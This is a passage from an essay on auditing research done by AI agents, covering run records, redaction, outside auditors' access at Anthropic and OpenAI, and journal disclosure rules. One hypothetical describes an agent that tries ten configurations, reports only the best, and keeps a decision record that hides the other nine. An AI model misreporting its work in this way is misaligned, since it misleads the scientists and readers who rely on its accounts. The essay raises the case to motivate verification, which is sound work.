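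Checking only the headline numbers can also mislead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that this happened when the judge in *Into the Unknown* graded Claude Opus 5.5. Opus failed only 14% of the traceability criteria, compared with 39% to 58% for the six agents that never passed the integrity gate, but the number checker certified a similarly small share of the numbers from all seven agents.

Checking a sample of the paper's numbers can't reveal runs that the paper leaves out, so the reader should also pick runs at random from the server and look for them in the paper. The invented paper used six of its 36 runs. If a reader picked two of the 36, there would be a 98% chance that at least one was missing from the paper.

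### Why authors can't always share the records

Private data can end up in logs as well as in datasets. A program that crashes on a patient's record may print that record in its error message. To keep such records private, someone inside the hospital could run the reader's script and send back only the totals, but the reader would have to trust that person to run the script unchanged.

Logs may also contain credentials, such as an API key, the code that lets a program use a paid service. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. Anyone who publishes a log containing a working key risks the same loss. Authors should search the logs for keys before sharing them and cancel any they find, because someone may already have copied them.

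Removing text from a log changes its hash, so a reader might mistake an innocent redaction for tampering. To avoid this, the ledger can store a hash of each sensitive field instead of the field itself. The author can then withhold the text without breaking the hash chain, and anyone who obtains the text later can confirm it is the original. The program should add random characters to a short secret before hashing it, because a reader could otherwise try possible values until one matched.

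Licences can prevent an author from sharing a dataset or a trained model. The author can still publish its name, version and hash, along with a script that downloads it from the owner. The script will fail if the owner withdraws that version, which is one reason to save the model's predictions too.

Records can also disappear when a laboratory closes its accounts or clears a full disk. An archived export protects against this only if the author makes it before anyone has a reason to ask for the records.

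### When only a chosen auditor sees the evidence

Another reason for companies to withhold records is that competitors could learn from them. A company may let a selected auditor see the evidence and then remove parts of the auditor's report before publication.

METR saw Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

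Readers can still examine the published evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. These figures support some acceleration, but they leave its size uncertain and don't show how much of it AI caused. METR's guess is about 80%, and a reader who accepts that figure is relying partly on METR's judgment of evidence that Anthropic withheld.

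That judgment was difficult because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another careful auditor might have reached a different conclusion. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

The private access was still worth having, because it revealed a difference that no outside reader could have discovered from the public report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

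METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The value of an auditor's verdict depends on the terms of access, which vary widely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce's access is not comparable to an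 employee's.

| Audit | What the auditor can see | What the company can withhold | What the auditor can tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review at Anthropic | One internal report | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything important to the findings |
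| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions |

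The October terms were the weakest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. When a company has a veto, outsiders see only the reviews it allows and can't count the ones that never appeared, so this is another case of selective reporting.

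Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the company's managers will see any findings withheld from the public.

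An auditor can also review the redactions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report, which covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" AI risk is premature. She says that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger. Outsiders can't improve those methods if they can't see the evidence.

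The objection is weaker when the audit answers a narrow question about a paper. An auditor needs very little judgment to report that three finished runs average 84.1%. The auditor can publish the script used for the check, and the company can publish a hash of the withheld records so that a later auditor can confirm the records are the same. Deciding whether the experiment supports the paper's conclusion requires interpretation, so readers who can't see the evidence should give much less weight to a single auditor's opinion on that question.

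### What should journals require?

Many journals already ask authors to disclose that they used AI. Trattner objects that the journals don't ask which choices the AI shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices during the work (*AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, PLOS Biology, December 2026).

Researchers seem to leave much of their use of language models unrecorded. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it suggested or which suggestions the researchers accepted, revised or rejected.

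Other proposals are more demanding. *Stay traceable*, a guide from the publisher Frontiers, advises authors to record their prompts, the model versions and the dates of use. It also advises them to keep a version-controlled log of what AI contributed at each stage, and to be ready to share these records. A journal could go further and require the full logs and code with every submission.

The burden depends on how the authors work. An agent's software can save every prompt automatically, so the main job is to remove private data and credentials from what may be thousands of pages. A scientist who asks a chatbot for advice several times a day would have to save those conversations by hand. A decision record is much shorter in both cases, but the scientist has to keep it up to date because reconstructing it from memory is less reliable.

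Short records are also easier to fake. In the invented paper, an honest decision record would show that the agent tried ten configurations and reported the one with the highest average. A dishonest record could leave out the other nine, and only the list of runs would expose the omission. But the list doesn't show why the agent chose these ten configurations or whether a person approved the choice, so the two kinds of record work best together.

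Some editors and researchers doubt that disclosure rules help at all. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that demanding but vague requirements have made authors less open about their use of AI. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, reports that the Journal of the American College of Cardiology doesn't require AI disclosures, though AI used to conduct the research still belongs in the methods section. Turner mainly objects that nobody can enforce such a rule, because dishonest authors can leave the disclosure box unchecked and only honest ones have to explain themselves.

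This is a strong argument against relying on statements about AI use, which a journal can't verify. It is a much weaker argument against requiring run records, because a reader can compare those with the paper. Even people who reject disclosure forms generally want authors to answer for their results. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) lists this among a scientist's duties, along with overseeing the agent and disclosing its contribution. A scientist will struggle to answer a question about a number if the run record behind it is gone.

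For research done by an agent, a journal could reasonably require the complete list of runs, the code, the saved results and a one-page decision record. Editors could ask for the full transcripts only when these leave a serious question unanswered. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this would take authors, so a journal should try it on a small number of submissions first.

### What to check in an hour, a day or a week

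The cheapest checks should come first, because a serious failure can make the expensive ones unnecessary. A reader with one hour could divide it like this:

1. Read the abstract and the main table, and check the arithmetic (10 minutes).
2. List every run, including failed and deleted ones, and compare the list with the paper (15 minutes).
3. Trace the headline numbers to their runs and recalculate the averages (15 minutes).
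4. Trace ten other numbers chosen at random (20 minutes).

If ten checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 26%, so this audit mainly catches papers with many errors. If no finished run supports a headline number, the reader should ask the author for an explanation before spending more time.

With a whole day, the reader can also:

- trace another 20 random numbers, to make 30 in total;
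- regenerate the tables and figures from the saved outputs;
- compare the runs with the plan that the agent recorded beforehand;
- read the code that divides the data and calculates the score;
- have models from two companies compare the paper with the code, and test every serious objection they raise.

With a week, a reader could repeat the most important comparison. For the invented paper, that would mean retraining the winning configuration and the baseline on a clean machine, with ten new seeds each, and scoring them once on fresh data with independently written code. If each run took 16 GPU-hours, like the average job in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the 20 runs would take 320 GPU-hours, or 40 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. If scores varied as much between seeds as before, the margin of error on the gain would be about ±0.6 points, small enough to tell a real gain of 1.2 points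 from zero.

While the models train, an expert in the field should read the paper alongside its records and judge whether the conclusion follows from the results. The auditor should then send any discrepancies to the author, allow time for a reply, and publish the findings with a list of what the audit did not check.
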